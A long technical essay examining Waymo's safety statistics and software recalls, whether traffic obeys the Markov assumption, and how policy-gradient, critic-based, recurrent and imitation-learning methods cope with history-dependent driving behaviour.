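These differences are too large to be due to chance. The analysis counts crashes regardless of fault, and anyone can check it because the crash reports are public and Waymo offers the data for download. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives its main result as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The advantage has therefore persisted as the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

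The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS reviewed 736 crashes of automated cars and judged that only 22% were serious enough that a human driver would normally have reported them to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. This 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's own figures, but the IIHS count includes milder crashes, so the results don't conflict.

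Several things limit what the comparison shows. The human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so Waymo's cars could be much safer than this average and still be no safer than an attentive driver. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and the cities have hardly any snow. Empty cars could lower the injury rate too, because they have no occupants to be hurt, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. This last problem is probably small, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, as Waymo points out, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as crashes with an injury.

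The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the expected 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169, and these make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The ego vehicle has less control over a rear-end crash when it is the one in front, but the published totals don't show how often that was the case.

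### Deaths, and the effect of pooling releases

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because, it says, it hasn't yet driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference. This follows from the rule of three. At RAND's human rate, people would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so a car no better than a human driver would have a 5% chance of causing none. Even a record without deaths would therefore barely reach 95% confidence that the car is better than average, and a single death would bring the confidence below that level. The record is almost no evidence that the car meets the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because a car that exactly met it would cause about 0.009 deaths over this distance. The ninety billion miles required are about 330 times what Waymo has driven.

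The reduction is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general, which gives some support for inferring the death rate from the injuries. The inference relies on fatal crashes being mostly severe versions of crashes that injure, so it fails for any type of accident that is rarely mild, and three serious crashes are too few to show what such accidents would look like. Waymo also cites its reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. People caused these crashes, so they can't include any that only an automated car would cause.

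Waymo's totals also combine every software release it has used without a driver. By the strict argument of 2017, they describe many different systems, most of which no longer exist. Waymo defends the pooling by noting that smaller samples have less statistical power, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a feature such as automatic emergency braking. How much the pooling matters depends on the severity of the crash. Suppose one release drives 20 million miles. Human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's average is about 13, so a release as bad as a human driver could be detected quickly. Human drivers would cause only about 0.2 deaths over the same distance, so no release will ever drive far enough for its own death rate to be measurable.

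### Dangerous behaviour that did not end in a crash

Regulators' documents show how a new software release can introduce a hazard that crash counts would not reveal. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) after media reports that Waymo's cars were breaking the law around school buses picking up or dropping off children. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

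NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, attributes the incidents to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and it had caused no such trouble before the release. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. The first known case followed on 22 September, and Waymo knew of 12 citations by mid-November, when it finished installing a correction. None of the incidents involved a collision.

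This is close to the danger described in the 2017 paper. The engineers changed how the system predicts intentions, and a rule about school buses failed in another part of the system. Tens of millions of earlier driverless miles contained no sign of the problem, because earlier releases didn't behave this way. The incidents also add nothing to the crash figures, although in one, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

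The correction didn't end the violations. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so a comparison with human drivers might favour Waymo here. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall was adequate. Claims Journal reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

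A second group of recalls concerns roads where the usual layout no longer applies. One followed an incident in April 2026 in which an unoccupied car encountered a flooded stretch of road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). Another covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In Phoenix, cars drove past signs for closed ramps once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

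The clustering of these events undermines the sampling argument's assumption that every hour of driving is an independent trial. All of Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next car to arrive will probably misread it too. Seven failures in one day may therefore reflect a single flaw. Similarly, a million miles on familiar streets provide much less evidence than a million independent trials would, because they repeatedly test the same abilities. The mileage given by the rule of three is therefore a minimum.

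Waymo began installing new software in June and returned to the freeways later that month. Rivers reports that in November it recalled its whole driverless fleet because cars had again entered closed freeway lanes, and issued a separate recall because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Days earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred the cars from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from cars entering the closed lanes. Its favourable crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it has no bearing on this dispute.

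## Do other road users really break the Markov assumption?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted in 2016 that other road users satisfy the Markov assumption, but they did not test it. Other researchers have since tested it on recorded traffic, and their results depend heavily on what counts as the state. The word "non-Markovian" also covers several kinds of behaviour that engineers must handle differently.

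### Four ways in which the past can matter

Drivers have intentions and temperaments that no sensor can measure. Suppose a car next to the ego vehicle is approaching a motorway exit. Its position and speed are the same whether or not its driver means to leave, but if it moved one lane closer to the exit a few seconds ago, leaving is more likely. The earlier lane change helps the prediction only because it is evidence of what the driver intends now. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) treats aggressiveness the same way, as a fixed trait that can be inferred only from how the car moves.

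Drivers also react late and remember earlier events. When the car in front brakes, the driver behind may take a second to respond, so their braking at any moment reflects the gap a second earlier. Memory can affect behaviour over longer periods. For example, a driver who has waited two minutes at a junction may accept a gap they would have refused on arrival.

Other drivers remember, among other things, how the ego vehicle has behaved. Suppose it edges towards the lane marking, then returns to the middle of its lane. A driver who saw this may take it for hesitation and close the gap, while one who looked up a moment later leaves the gap open. A reaction to the ego vehicle's *present* action would not break the Markov assumption, because the transition probabilities P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) already depend on that action. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*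 (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving-simulator study that modelled human acceleration as a linear function of the motion of both cars. Drivers responded significantly differently to an automated car that yielded, one that did not, and one that adapted to them. This suggests that drivers judge what kind of car they are dealing with, which they can do only from its earlier moves.

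Over months or years, people may also learn how automated cars behave. If drivers in a city discover that robotaxis always give way, more of them will cut in. This hardly affects a single merge, because nobody learns much in 25 seconds, but a policy trained on last year's traffic may then meet drivers who behave differently from those in its training data. Strictly speaking, this is a separate problem from non-Markovian behaviour, because a process whose probabilities change with the date can still have the Markov property on any given day.

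### Enlarging the state

There is a formal reply to all of this, which is that any process becomes Markov if the state contains enough of the past. Let the new state be the whole history up to step *t*:

*h*ₜ = (*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂, *a*₂, …, *s*ₜ)

Because *h*ₜ already contains all earlier events, they can't add anything to the prediction of *h*ₜ₊₁ once *h*ₜ is known, no matter how drivers behave. Whether drivers break the Markov assumption therefore depends on how the state is defined.

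A short history is often enough to restore the Markov property. A process is Markov of order *k* if its last *k* states contain everything useful for predicting the next one, and the ordinary Markov property is order 1. If a driver reacts after a one-second delay and the policy makes ten decisions a second, the state needs the present frame and the ten before it.

The alternative is to add the hidden variables themselves to the state. In the model that Sunberg and colleagues used, the state lists each car's position and velocity together with its driver's traits, such as preferred speed and politeness. The remaining randomness is independent from one step to the next, so once the full state is known, the past doesn't help predict what happens next. However, the ego vehicle can't observe the drivers' traits. In a simulated task of crossing a four-lane motorway, a planner that knew every driver's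 traits did significantly better than one that assumed every driver was average. Planners that inferred the traits from the cars' movements did nearly as well as the one that knew them.

A road user's intention does not break the Markov assumption if it has left no trace in the observed history, because that history cannot then help predict the move. The model correctly treats the move as random, so traffic can be unpredictable even when the state has the Markov property.

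The practical question is how much the state must include and whether the car can observe it. Adding history makes the state much larger. If a frame holds four numbers for each of 20 cars, the present takes 80 numbers, and ten seconds of history at ten frames per second takes 8,000. A network can take in that many, but it has to generalise from similar histories. Some history is also missing at times, since the system has only two seconds of data on a car that came into sensor range two seconds ago. Enlarging the state doesn't help in practice when other road users adapt slowly, because engineers could add the date but the training data contains no future dates.

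Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a state that included the motion of other road users in earlier frames, and they named models with a hidden state as one possible solution. They still thought that the MDP framework and its extensions could lead to impractical algorithms because other road users are so unpredictable.

### Testing recorded trajectories

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors*, tested the Markov assumption directly on car-following, where one vehicle drives behind another in the same lane. Their state consisted of the two vehicles' speeds and the distance between them.

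The Markov property is a statement about conditional independence. Take all the moments at which both cars were doing 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart. If the property holds, knowing what the cars did five seconds before any of these moments should not improve the prediction of what they do next. Exact matches like this hardly ever recur in real data, so Li and colleagues used a test that Zhou and colleagues had published in 2023, which relies on neural networks. One network predicts each state from the state before it. Another works backwards and estimates each state from the one after it. If the present separates the past from the future, the errors of the two networks are unrelated, so that

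average of (forward error at a later step × backward error at an earlier step) ≈ 0

The test calculates these errors on characteristic functions, which encode a whole probability distribution. It can therefore also detect when the past changes the spread of outcomes but not their average.

If a trajectory failed the test, Li and colleagues let the prediction use the last two states, then three, and so on up to ten. They defined the trajectory's order as the first number of states at which the test no longer found a dependence on earlier states. They ran every test at the 5% and 1% significance levels, and the 5% level is harder to pass.

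Li and colleagues used two datasets. The first consists of trajectories longer than 70 seconds that Lyft's self-driving fleet recorded between October 2019 and March 2020. The second comes from an experiment on public roads in Tampa, Florida, in November 2020. A human driver led a line of five cars and repeatedly sped up and slowed down. The next two cars used adaptive cruise control, and Li and colleagues count them as automated vehicles. Humans drove the last two.

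| Following vehicle | Trajectories | Passed at 1% level | Passed at 5% level | Mean order at 1% level | Mean order at 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft data, automated | 21 | 81% | 71% | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| Lyft data, human | 134 | 67% | 60% | 1.49 | 2.11 |
| Tampa data, cruise control | 54 | 54% | 33% | 1.74 | 2.63 |
| Tampa data, human | 61 | 31% | 25% | 3.18 | 4.13 |

If every trajectory were Markov in these three variables, about 5% would fail at the 5% level. But 40% of the human trajectories in the Lyft data failed, and 75% of those in Tampa. This is good evidence that present speeds and distance often leave out useful information. A pass is weaker evidence that a trajectory is Markov, because the test may have missed a dependence in a recording of a minute or two.

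Li and colleagues conclude that automated vehicles have stronger Markov properties than human drivers. The Lyft data gives this little support. The mean orders there do not differ significantly, and with only 21 automated trajectories, the difference in pass rates could easily be due to chance. In Tampa the mean orders do differ significantly, but the 61 human segments are two-minute pieces of longer drives by the two cars at the back of the line, so they are weak evidence about drivers in general. The greater variation among human trajectories is more interesting. At the 5% level, the standard deviation of their order was about twice that of the automated ones in both datasets, with most human trajectories needing little history and a few needing a lot.

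It is also unclear how long the measured memory is. Li and colleagues report the orders in seconds, but they give the sampling rate as 10 Hz and the interval between data points as one second, which can't both be right. If the rate is right, the mean order of 4.13 in Tampa corresponds to about 0.4 seconds. The test covered only car-following, so merging and lane changes, where hidden intentions probably matter most, remain untested.

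### Memory, or a variable left out?

A failed test shows that the past helps to predict the future even when the chosen state is known, which need not mean that the driver remembers anything. Two thirds of the segments from cruise-control cars failed at the 5% level, although no human was choosing their speed. The three variables leave out any internal quantities that the cars' controllers may keep from one moment to the next, as well as the engine's delay in responding to a command.

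Acceleration is missing too. Suppose the leading car's driver alternately speeds up and slows down, and the car is now travelling at 12 metres per second. Its speed a moment ago shows whether it is speeding up or slowing down, which helps to predict its next speed. The test can therefore fail because of the leading car, even if the driver behind has no memory. This can't be the whole explanation, because segments with deliberate speed changes passed at least as often as those at a steady speed. Measurement may also contribute. When readings are noisy, earlier readings help to establish where the car is now, and smoothing the data mixes neighbouring moments together.

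Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Context Is Not Enough*, discuss the same ambiguity in models of car-following. They write a driver's acceleration as

acceleration = *f*(distance, speed, speed difference) + δ(*t*) + noise

where δ(*t*) is a deviation that persists from one moment to the next. Many older models omit it and treat every deviation as fresh noise. A persistent deviation may come from memory, but also from an unobserved intention or from a cue that the dataset lacks. Brake lights are a good example. A driver who sees them come on may ease off before the distance or the speeds have changed, and in a dataset without brake lights this looks like behaviour that the present cannot explain.

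The cause of apparently non-Markovian behaviour makes little difference for prediction alone, because history can substitute for a missing variable, but it matters a lot to an engineer choosing the state. A car can measure brake lights, indicators and acceleration directly, so they are easy to add. Intentions have to be inferred, and true memory requires stored history. History is also less reliable than measuring the missing variable, because it works only as long as that variable keeps leaving the same traces.

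### How much history improves prediction

Several studies that Li and colleagues cite test whether a car-following model predicts better when it is given more of the past. In *Capturing Car-Following Behaviors by Deep Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2018) fed a neural network the speeds, speed differences and distances between the cars from several recent time steps. The network simulated recorded drives significantly more accurately than existing models. It was also more flexible than the simpler formulas in those models, so history may not explain all of the gain. Comparing different lengths of history in the same network avoids this problem, and Li and colleagues report that the network predicted best with ten seconds.

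Zhang, Wang and Sun (2023), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression*, also found that the influence of past driving lasts about ten seconds. They used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that calculates a car's acceleration from its current speed, its distance to the car ahead and the difference in their speeds. They let the model's error at each 0.2-second step depend on its earlier errors, and fitted the result to drone recordings of German motorways. A driver who accelerated harder than the formula predicts tended to keep doing so for up to five seconds, and then to accelerate less than predicted between five and ten seconds later, which looks like overshooting and then correcting.

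However, much of the benefit came from very recent history. In five-second simulations, the typical error in acceleration was 0.32 metres per second squared without history, 0.18 with one earlier step, and 0.17 with five. The error in distance fell from 0.60 metres to 0.49 and then to 0.43. Using one earlier step is much like adding the car's latest acceleration to the state, so a large part of the apparent memory may be drivers holding the pedal steady.

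Pei, Pan and colleagues compared two models of drivers' reaction delay in *Empirical Evidence and Stability Analysis of the Linear Car-Following Model*. On an otherwise empty road in Beijing, four drivers each made four trips behind a lead car whose speed varied between 30 and 60 km/h. In the traditional model, a driver responds to the speed difference between the cars after a fixed delay. In the memory model, the driver responds to a weighted average of past speed differences, with weights that rise to a peak and then fade as the differences get older. The memory model fitted better in all 16 trials, but in 14 of them it reduced the error by less than 2%. It includes the fixed delay as a limiting case, so it could hardly have fitted worse. Both models make behaviour depend on the past, so comparing them does not test whether that dependence is needed.

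None of these methods can observe a driver's mental state. *Autonomous discovery of traffic laws with AI traffic scientists* (2026) measures how long a vehicle's past motion stays correlated with its present motion, and explicitly distinguishes this from what the driver remembers.

### Do people treat automated cars differently?

If people are learning how automated cars behave, they should by now drive differently around those cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for such a difference in traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. Human drivers cut in ahead of the Waymo 706 times, with a median gap of 7.58 metres, and ahead of other human drivers 3,172 times, with a median gap of 9.57 metres. The difference remained when the researchers compared only cut-ins at similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres).

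The difference is statistically clear but small compared with the ordinary variation between cut-ins. If one cut-in of each kind were picked at random, the gap in front of the Waymo would be the smaller one about 57% of the time. Gaps below 10 metres were more common in front of the Waymo (68% against 52%), but gaps below 5 metres were less common (9% against 14%), so drivers were not simply bolder.

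Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may exploit a car that they expect to give way, or they may correctly judge that a smaller gap is safe in front of a car that brakes reliably. Both would be forms of learning. But the Waymo also tends to leave more room ahead of it, which may affect where people cut in, and the traffic around the comparison cars may have been denser. Some of the recorded cut-ins may also be fragments of a manoeuvre or tracking errors, because the median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, barely above the method's 0.5-second minimum, while the example that the study describes in detail took 2.5 seconds.

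Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, used the same Waymo dataset but declined to draw firm conclusions from it because of its inaccuracies. They also review earlier field experiments. In one with 18 participants, human drivers accepted smaller gaps around automated cars. In another, drivers following an automated car behaved differently only if they could see it was automated. The second result is more informative for learning because it indicates that people were responding to what they expected of an automated car, not only to how it moved.

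Riders interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) also described the cars as overly cautious, which let other vehicles cut them off. Such accounts show that drivers cut in ahead of robotaxis, but not that they do so more often than with a cautious human driver.

Average behaviour can also change without anyone adapting. For example, a larger share of automated trucks can change which vehicles people follow. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, separated this effect from changes in how people follow each type of vehicle. In its model, the type of vehicle ahead mattered mainly because it affected how often drivers closed up behind a truck, and less because it affected how they followed it afterwards. Following behaviour varied far more between individual drivers than between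 types of vehicle ahead, so a driver's temperament may be more useful to include in the state than the type of vehicle ahead.

These comparisons all describe behaviour over a single period. Researchers would have to observe the same city, or the same drivers, repeatedly as automated cars become familiar to measure slow change. Chung and colleagues report that drivers become more cooperative over repeated lane changes, but only in a simulation. They estimated from the recordings how much drivers gain by cooperating or by pushing in, then let simulated drivers adjust their behaviour according to those gains.

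## Can a policy be learned without the Markov assumption?

Methods that estimate Q need the Markov assumption because they score each action by the value of the state that follows it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that policy-gradient methods can do without the assumption, because the formula for the gradient holds however other road users behave. They called this "more an observation than a novel derivation", since the formula was already well known.

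### The gradient for a whole episode

Let τ be everything that happens in one episode, *h*ₜ the history up to and including state *s*ₜ, and θ the parameters of the policy. The probability of the episode is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

P(τ) = P(*s*₁) × Π π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) × P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The last factor describes the environment, including the other drivers. It can depend on the entire history, whereas in an MDP it would depend only on *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ.

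The expected return is the sum of P(τ)R(τ) over all possible episodes. Changing θ changes how probable each episode is but not the return it earns. Since ∇P = P∇log P, the gradient is

∇E[R] = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ)]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, with one group of terms for the environment and one for the policy. The environment's terms don't contain θ, so their gradient is zero however complicated they are. This leaves Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper:

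∇E[R] = E[R(τ) Σ ∇log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)]

The learner can calculate the expression in brackets from a single episode, using only its own policy and the return. The average over many episodes is the true gradient, so the estimate is unbiased. R can be any function of the episode, so the reward may also depend on history.

The proof requires that the environment respond only to what the car does, and not directly to the policy's parameters θ. This is reasonable within one merge, because other drivers can see the car's movements but not its network. It may fail over months as drivers get used to robotaxis, because their behaviour then already depends on θ when a merge begins. The formula then leaves out how changing the policy would change what drivers expect. The condition also fails if the other cars in a simulation are copies of the learner that change as it learns. The 2016 demonstration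 avoided this by training against reference cars that were not learning at the time.

### Baselines and a Q for histories

Lemma 1 of the paper states exactly which baselines the learner may subtract from the return to reduce noise. The baseline at step *t* may depend on θ and on the whole history *h*ₜ, but not on *a*ₜ or anything later. Its average contribution is then zero, because the probabilities of the available actions always add up to 1:

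Σ π_θ(*a* | *s*ₜ) ∇log π_θ(*a* | *s*ₜ) = Σ ∇π_θ(*a* | *s*ₜ) = ∇1 = 0

Lemma 2 replaces the return with a history-dependent Q. Q(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the expected return of the episode given everything up to and including action *a*ₜ, and V(*h*ₜ) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take. The advantage, Q − V, is how much better an action is than the policy's average after that history. Using the advantage in place of the return also gives an unbiased gradient.

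Histories hardly ever repeat, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that the advantage is harder to estimate without the Markov assumption. In their experiments, they kept the full return and subtracted a baseline fitted by linear regression during training.

### A signal that the state does not record

An invented two-step example shows what the full return can capture. In the first step, the ego vehicle signals with probability θ. In the second, its only option is to move over. If the vehicle signalled, the other driver yields and the return is 1. Otherwise, the driver doesn't yield and the return is −1. The second state records positions and speeds but not the signal, so it is the same in both cases.

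The expected return is θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1. Its gradient is 2, so the car should signal more often.

| First action | Probability | Return | ∇log π | Return × ∇log π | One-step critic's value of the second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | θ | 1 | 1/θ | 1/θ | 2θ − 1 |
| No signal | 1 − θ | −1 | −1/(1 − θ) | 1/(1 − θ) | 2θ − 1 |

Weighting the fifth column by the probabilities gives 1 + 1 = 2, the correct gradient.

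A critic is a learned estimate of the value function. A one-step critic scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the next state, as in the equation for Q. Here it assigns the second state a single value, the average return of 2θ − 1, whether or not the car signalled. Both actions therefore get the same score, the estimated gradient is zero, and more data won't change this. A critic that used the history would assign the second state a value of 1 after a signal and −1 without one.

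Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, used this failure to test for hidden state. They estimated values with a one-step method, which assumes the Markov property, and from full returns, which don't require it. The two estimates always agree in an MDP, and the paper proves that the estimates almost always differ in a broad class of problems with hidden state. In the signalling example, the one-step estimate of a signal's value is 2θ − 1 and the estimate from full returns is 1. Allen and colleagues also trained agents with memory to reduce the difference. These agents often did significantly better than the same agents trained without this objective, and never did worse.

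### What an unbiased gradient leaves unsolved

A correct gradient can improve a policy only as far as the policy's inputs allow. In the earlier merge example, a policy that sees only present positions and speeds can reach an expected return of at most 0.6, even though Theorem 1 gives it an unbiased gradient. A policy that recognises from past behaviour which four drivers in five will yield would move over for them and wait otherwise, for an expected return of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claimed only that their class of policies contained some that were good enough, not that it contained the best one.

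The noise also grows with the length of the episode. When returns are 1 or −1, the average squared size of the gradient estimate is the sum of the average squared sizes of the steps' terms. If the steps are alike, a merge of 250 steps therefore needs roughly 250 times as many episodes as a single decision for the same precision, even if only a few steps affected the outcome. The 2016 paper shortened the effective episode about tenfold by splitting decisions into a hierarchy called the options graph.

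Learned critics became popular because they reduce this noise. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a compromise between one-step critics and full returns. At each step they compute the surprise

δₜ = *r*ₜ + γV(*s*ₜ₊₁) − V(*s*ₜ)

where *r*ₜ is the immediate reward and γ is a discount on later rewards. The advantage of an action is the sum of the surprises from that step onwards, with the surprise *l* steps later multiplied by (γλ)ˡ. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step critic. Setting it to 1 gives the full return minus a baseline, which adds no bias however wrong V is. In between, errors in V bias the gradient, and Schulman and colleagues warned that bias is worse than noise because even unlimited data can't remove it.

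With γ = 1, this method estimates the gradient in the signalling example as 2λ. At the common setting of λ = 0.95 that is 1.9, close to the true value of 2. But the estimate shrinks with every step on which the state doesn't yet show how the other driver has reacted. After three seconds at ten decisions a second, it includes only a little over a fifth of the benefit. If signalling means slowing down, which reduces the immediate reward by 1, the true gradient is 2 − 1 = 1. With this delay the estimate is about −0.55, so the policy learns not to signal. The bias is much smaller if the other driver visibly eases off within a second, because the state then records the reaction.

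### How much current methods rely on a critic

Most reinforcement learning for driving still uses a critic. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, describes Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as the dominant algorithm among those that don't learn a model of the environment. PPO limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy and usually calculates advantages with Schulman and colleagues' method. *TerraTransfer* (2026) trains its simulated drivers with PPO, using a γ of 0.99 and a λ of 0.95. GIGAFLOW and GPUDrive, two simulators that run many traffic scenes in parallel, also use PPO, and *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes their policies as choosing each action from the current observation. These systems therefore rely on the Markov assumption to some extent,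 and more so when an action's effects take a long time to show in the state.

Driving models built on vision-language models often use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method without a critic. *RAF-VLA* (2026) calls it the standard choice for fine-tuning recent models of this type. In *FocusDrive* (2026), the model samples a group of plans for the same scene and scores each for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. A plan's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO has no value function for a missing variable to bias. But the model commits to a complete trajectory in one decision, and the benchmark scores it against traffic that doesn't react. The method avoids the critic's bias here partly because the task leaves out the long interactions in which that bias would matter.

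Methods without a critic perform worse on longer tasks. *Learning Without Critics?* (De Oliveira, Frujeri et al., 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and other critic-free variants on five standard control problems, with ten training runs for each configuration. PPO did substantially better on all except CartPole, a short task of balancing a pole on a cart. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose episodes never end early, none of the critic-free methods learned anything useful without discounting. GRPO was probably at a disadvantage because its groups consisted of unrelated episodes that happened to run in parallel. The states in these problems are also complete, so the critic had none of the bias it would have in traffic. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of a critic in reducing noise, which a developer still has to weigh against the bias.

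### Policies with memory

Giving the policy a memory addresses both problems. The policy can then respond differently to Monday's and Tuesday's drivers, and a critic with the same memory can take into account whether the car signalled. The proof of Theorem 1 still holds if π_θ(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) replaces π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), because the environment's terms drop out as before. The 2016 paper mentions recurrent networks as one option for such a policy.

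A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it at every step from the previous hidden state and the new observation. The policy chooses its action from the hidden state. In 2015 Hausknecht and Stone replaced the stack of recent frames in a game-playing network with a recurrent layer that received one frame at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) reports that the recurrent network matched the original's performance and did better when part of the game's state could not be observed. It adds that a fixed-size hidden state limits how much information can pass through. A transformer avoids this limit by keeping the earlier observations and calculating which ones matter for the current decision, but it needs more computation as the history grows longer.

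Memory helps most when the current observation is incomplete. In a simulated drug-dosing task, *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) found only a limited difference between recurrent and memoryless policies when the learner could observe the full state. With missing and noisy measurements, the recurrent policies performed far better.

The network may not have to learn what to remember. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, left the recurrent part at its random initial values and trained only the layers that read from it. These networks could recall information over hundreds of steps and matched fully trained ones on most tasks, with less than half as many trainable parameters. This works because a random network's hidden state still depends on past inputs, so the trained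 layers can learn to extract information about them. None of the tasks involved traffic, where a policy would have to remember the relevant movements of many cars at once.

### The copycat problem

In imitation learning, more history can make a policy worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a recorded driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. If the recording has 300 decisions, first to brake and then to accelerate, a policy that always repeats the driver's previous action gets 299 of them right. A network given two successive frames can infer the previous action from them and learn this shortcut. On the road, the policy then keeps repeating its own braking, so the car never sets off.

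Wen and colleagues expected the problem wherever successive expert actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover past actions from the history it receives. They tested this by training policies to imitate experts on six simulated robots, with two frames as input. They then used a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the experts' for all six robots. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the imitator. Imitators earned less reward the more predictable they were relative to their experts. To address this, Wen and colleagues train the policy network to discard information about the previous action unless it also helps to identify the next one.

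Ordinary validation doesn't reveal this fault, because a planner that merely continues the car's earlier motion also predicts unseen recordings well. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) therefore introduces a benchmark, built from Waymo recordings, that pairs the same one second of history with different destinations. Such a planner fails when the new destination requires a turn.

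A network can also infer the past action indirectly. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) describes a system that shifts earlier frames to line up with the car's present position. How far irrelevant background features move then reveals the car's recent motion, so the developers mask those features. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) addresses a similar shortcut, in which a planner relies on the car's current motion and neglects the scene. Its method processes scene and motion information separately before combining them, and the paper reports less reliance on the shortcut.

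In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trace the trouble to a more general cause: the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrations cover very few of them. On four tasks with real robot arms that all required memory, policies that saw only the current frame succeeded 14.4% of the time on average. Adding a plain history of frames lowered this to 12.8%, but also requiring the network to predict past actions raised it to 31.8%. The best method kept only a few key frames, such as the moment a drawer opened, and succeeded 53.6% of the time.

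They also trained the network to output exactly what it needed to remember, which in a simulated password-entry task was the number of buttons the robot had already pressed. The network got better at this on unseen expert demonstrations. But when the robot acted for itself, the accuracy of these outputs fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. With more data, the plain history eventually performed as well as the key frames on one of the real tasks. Selecting key frames in this way is still too slow for driving, because the vision-language model that picks them took three to five seconds per query.

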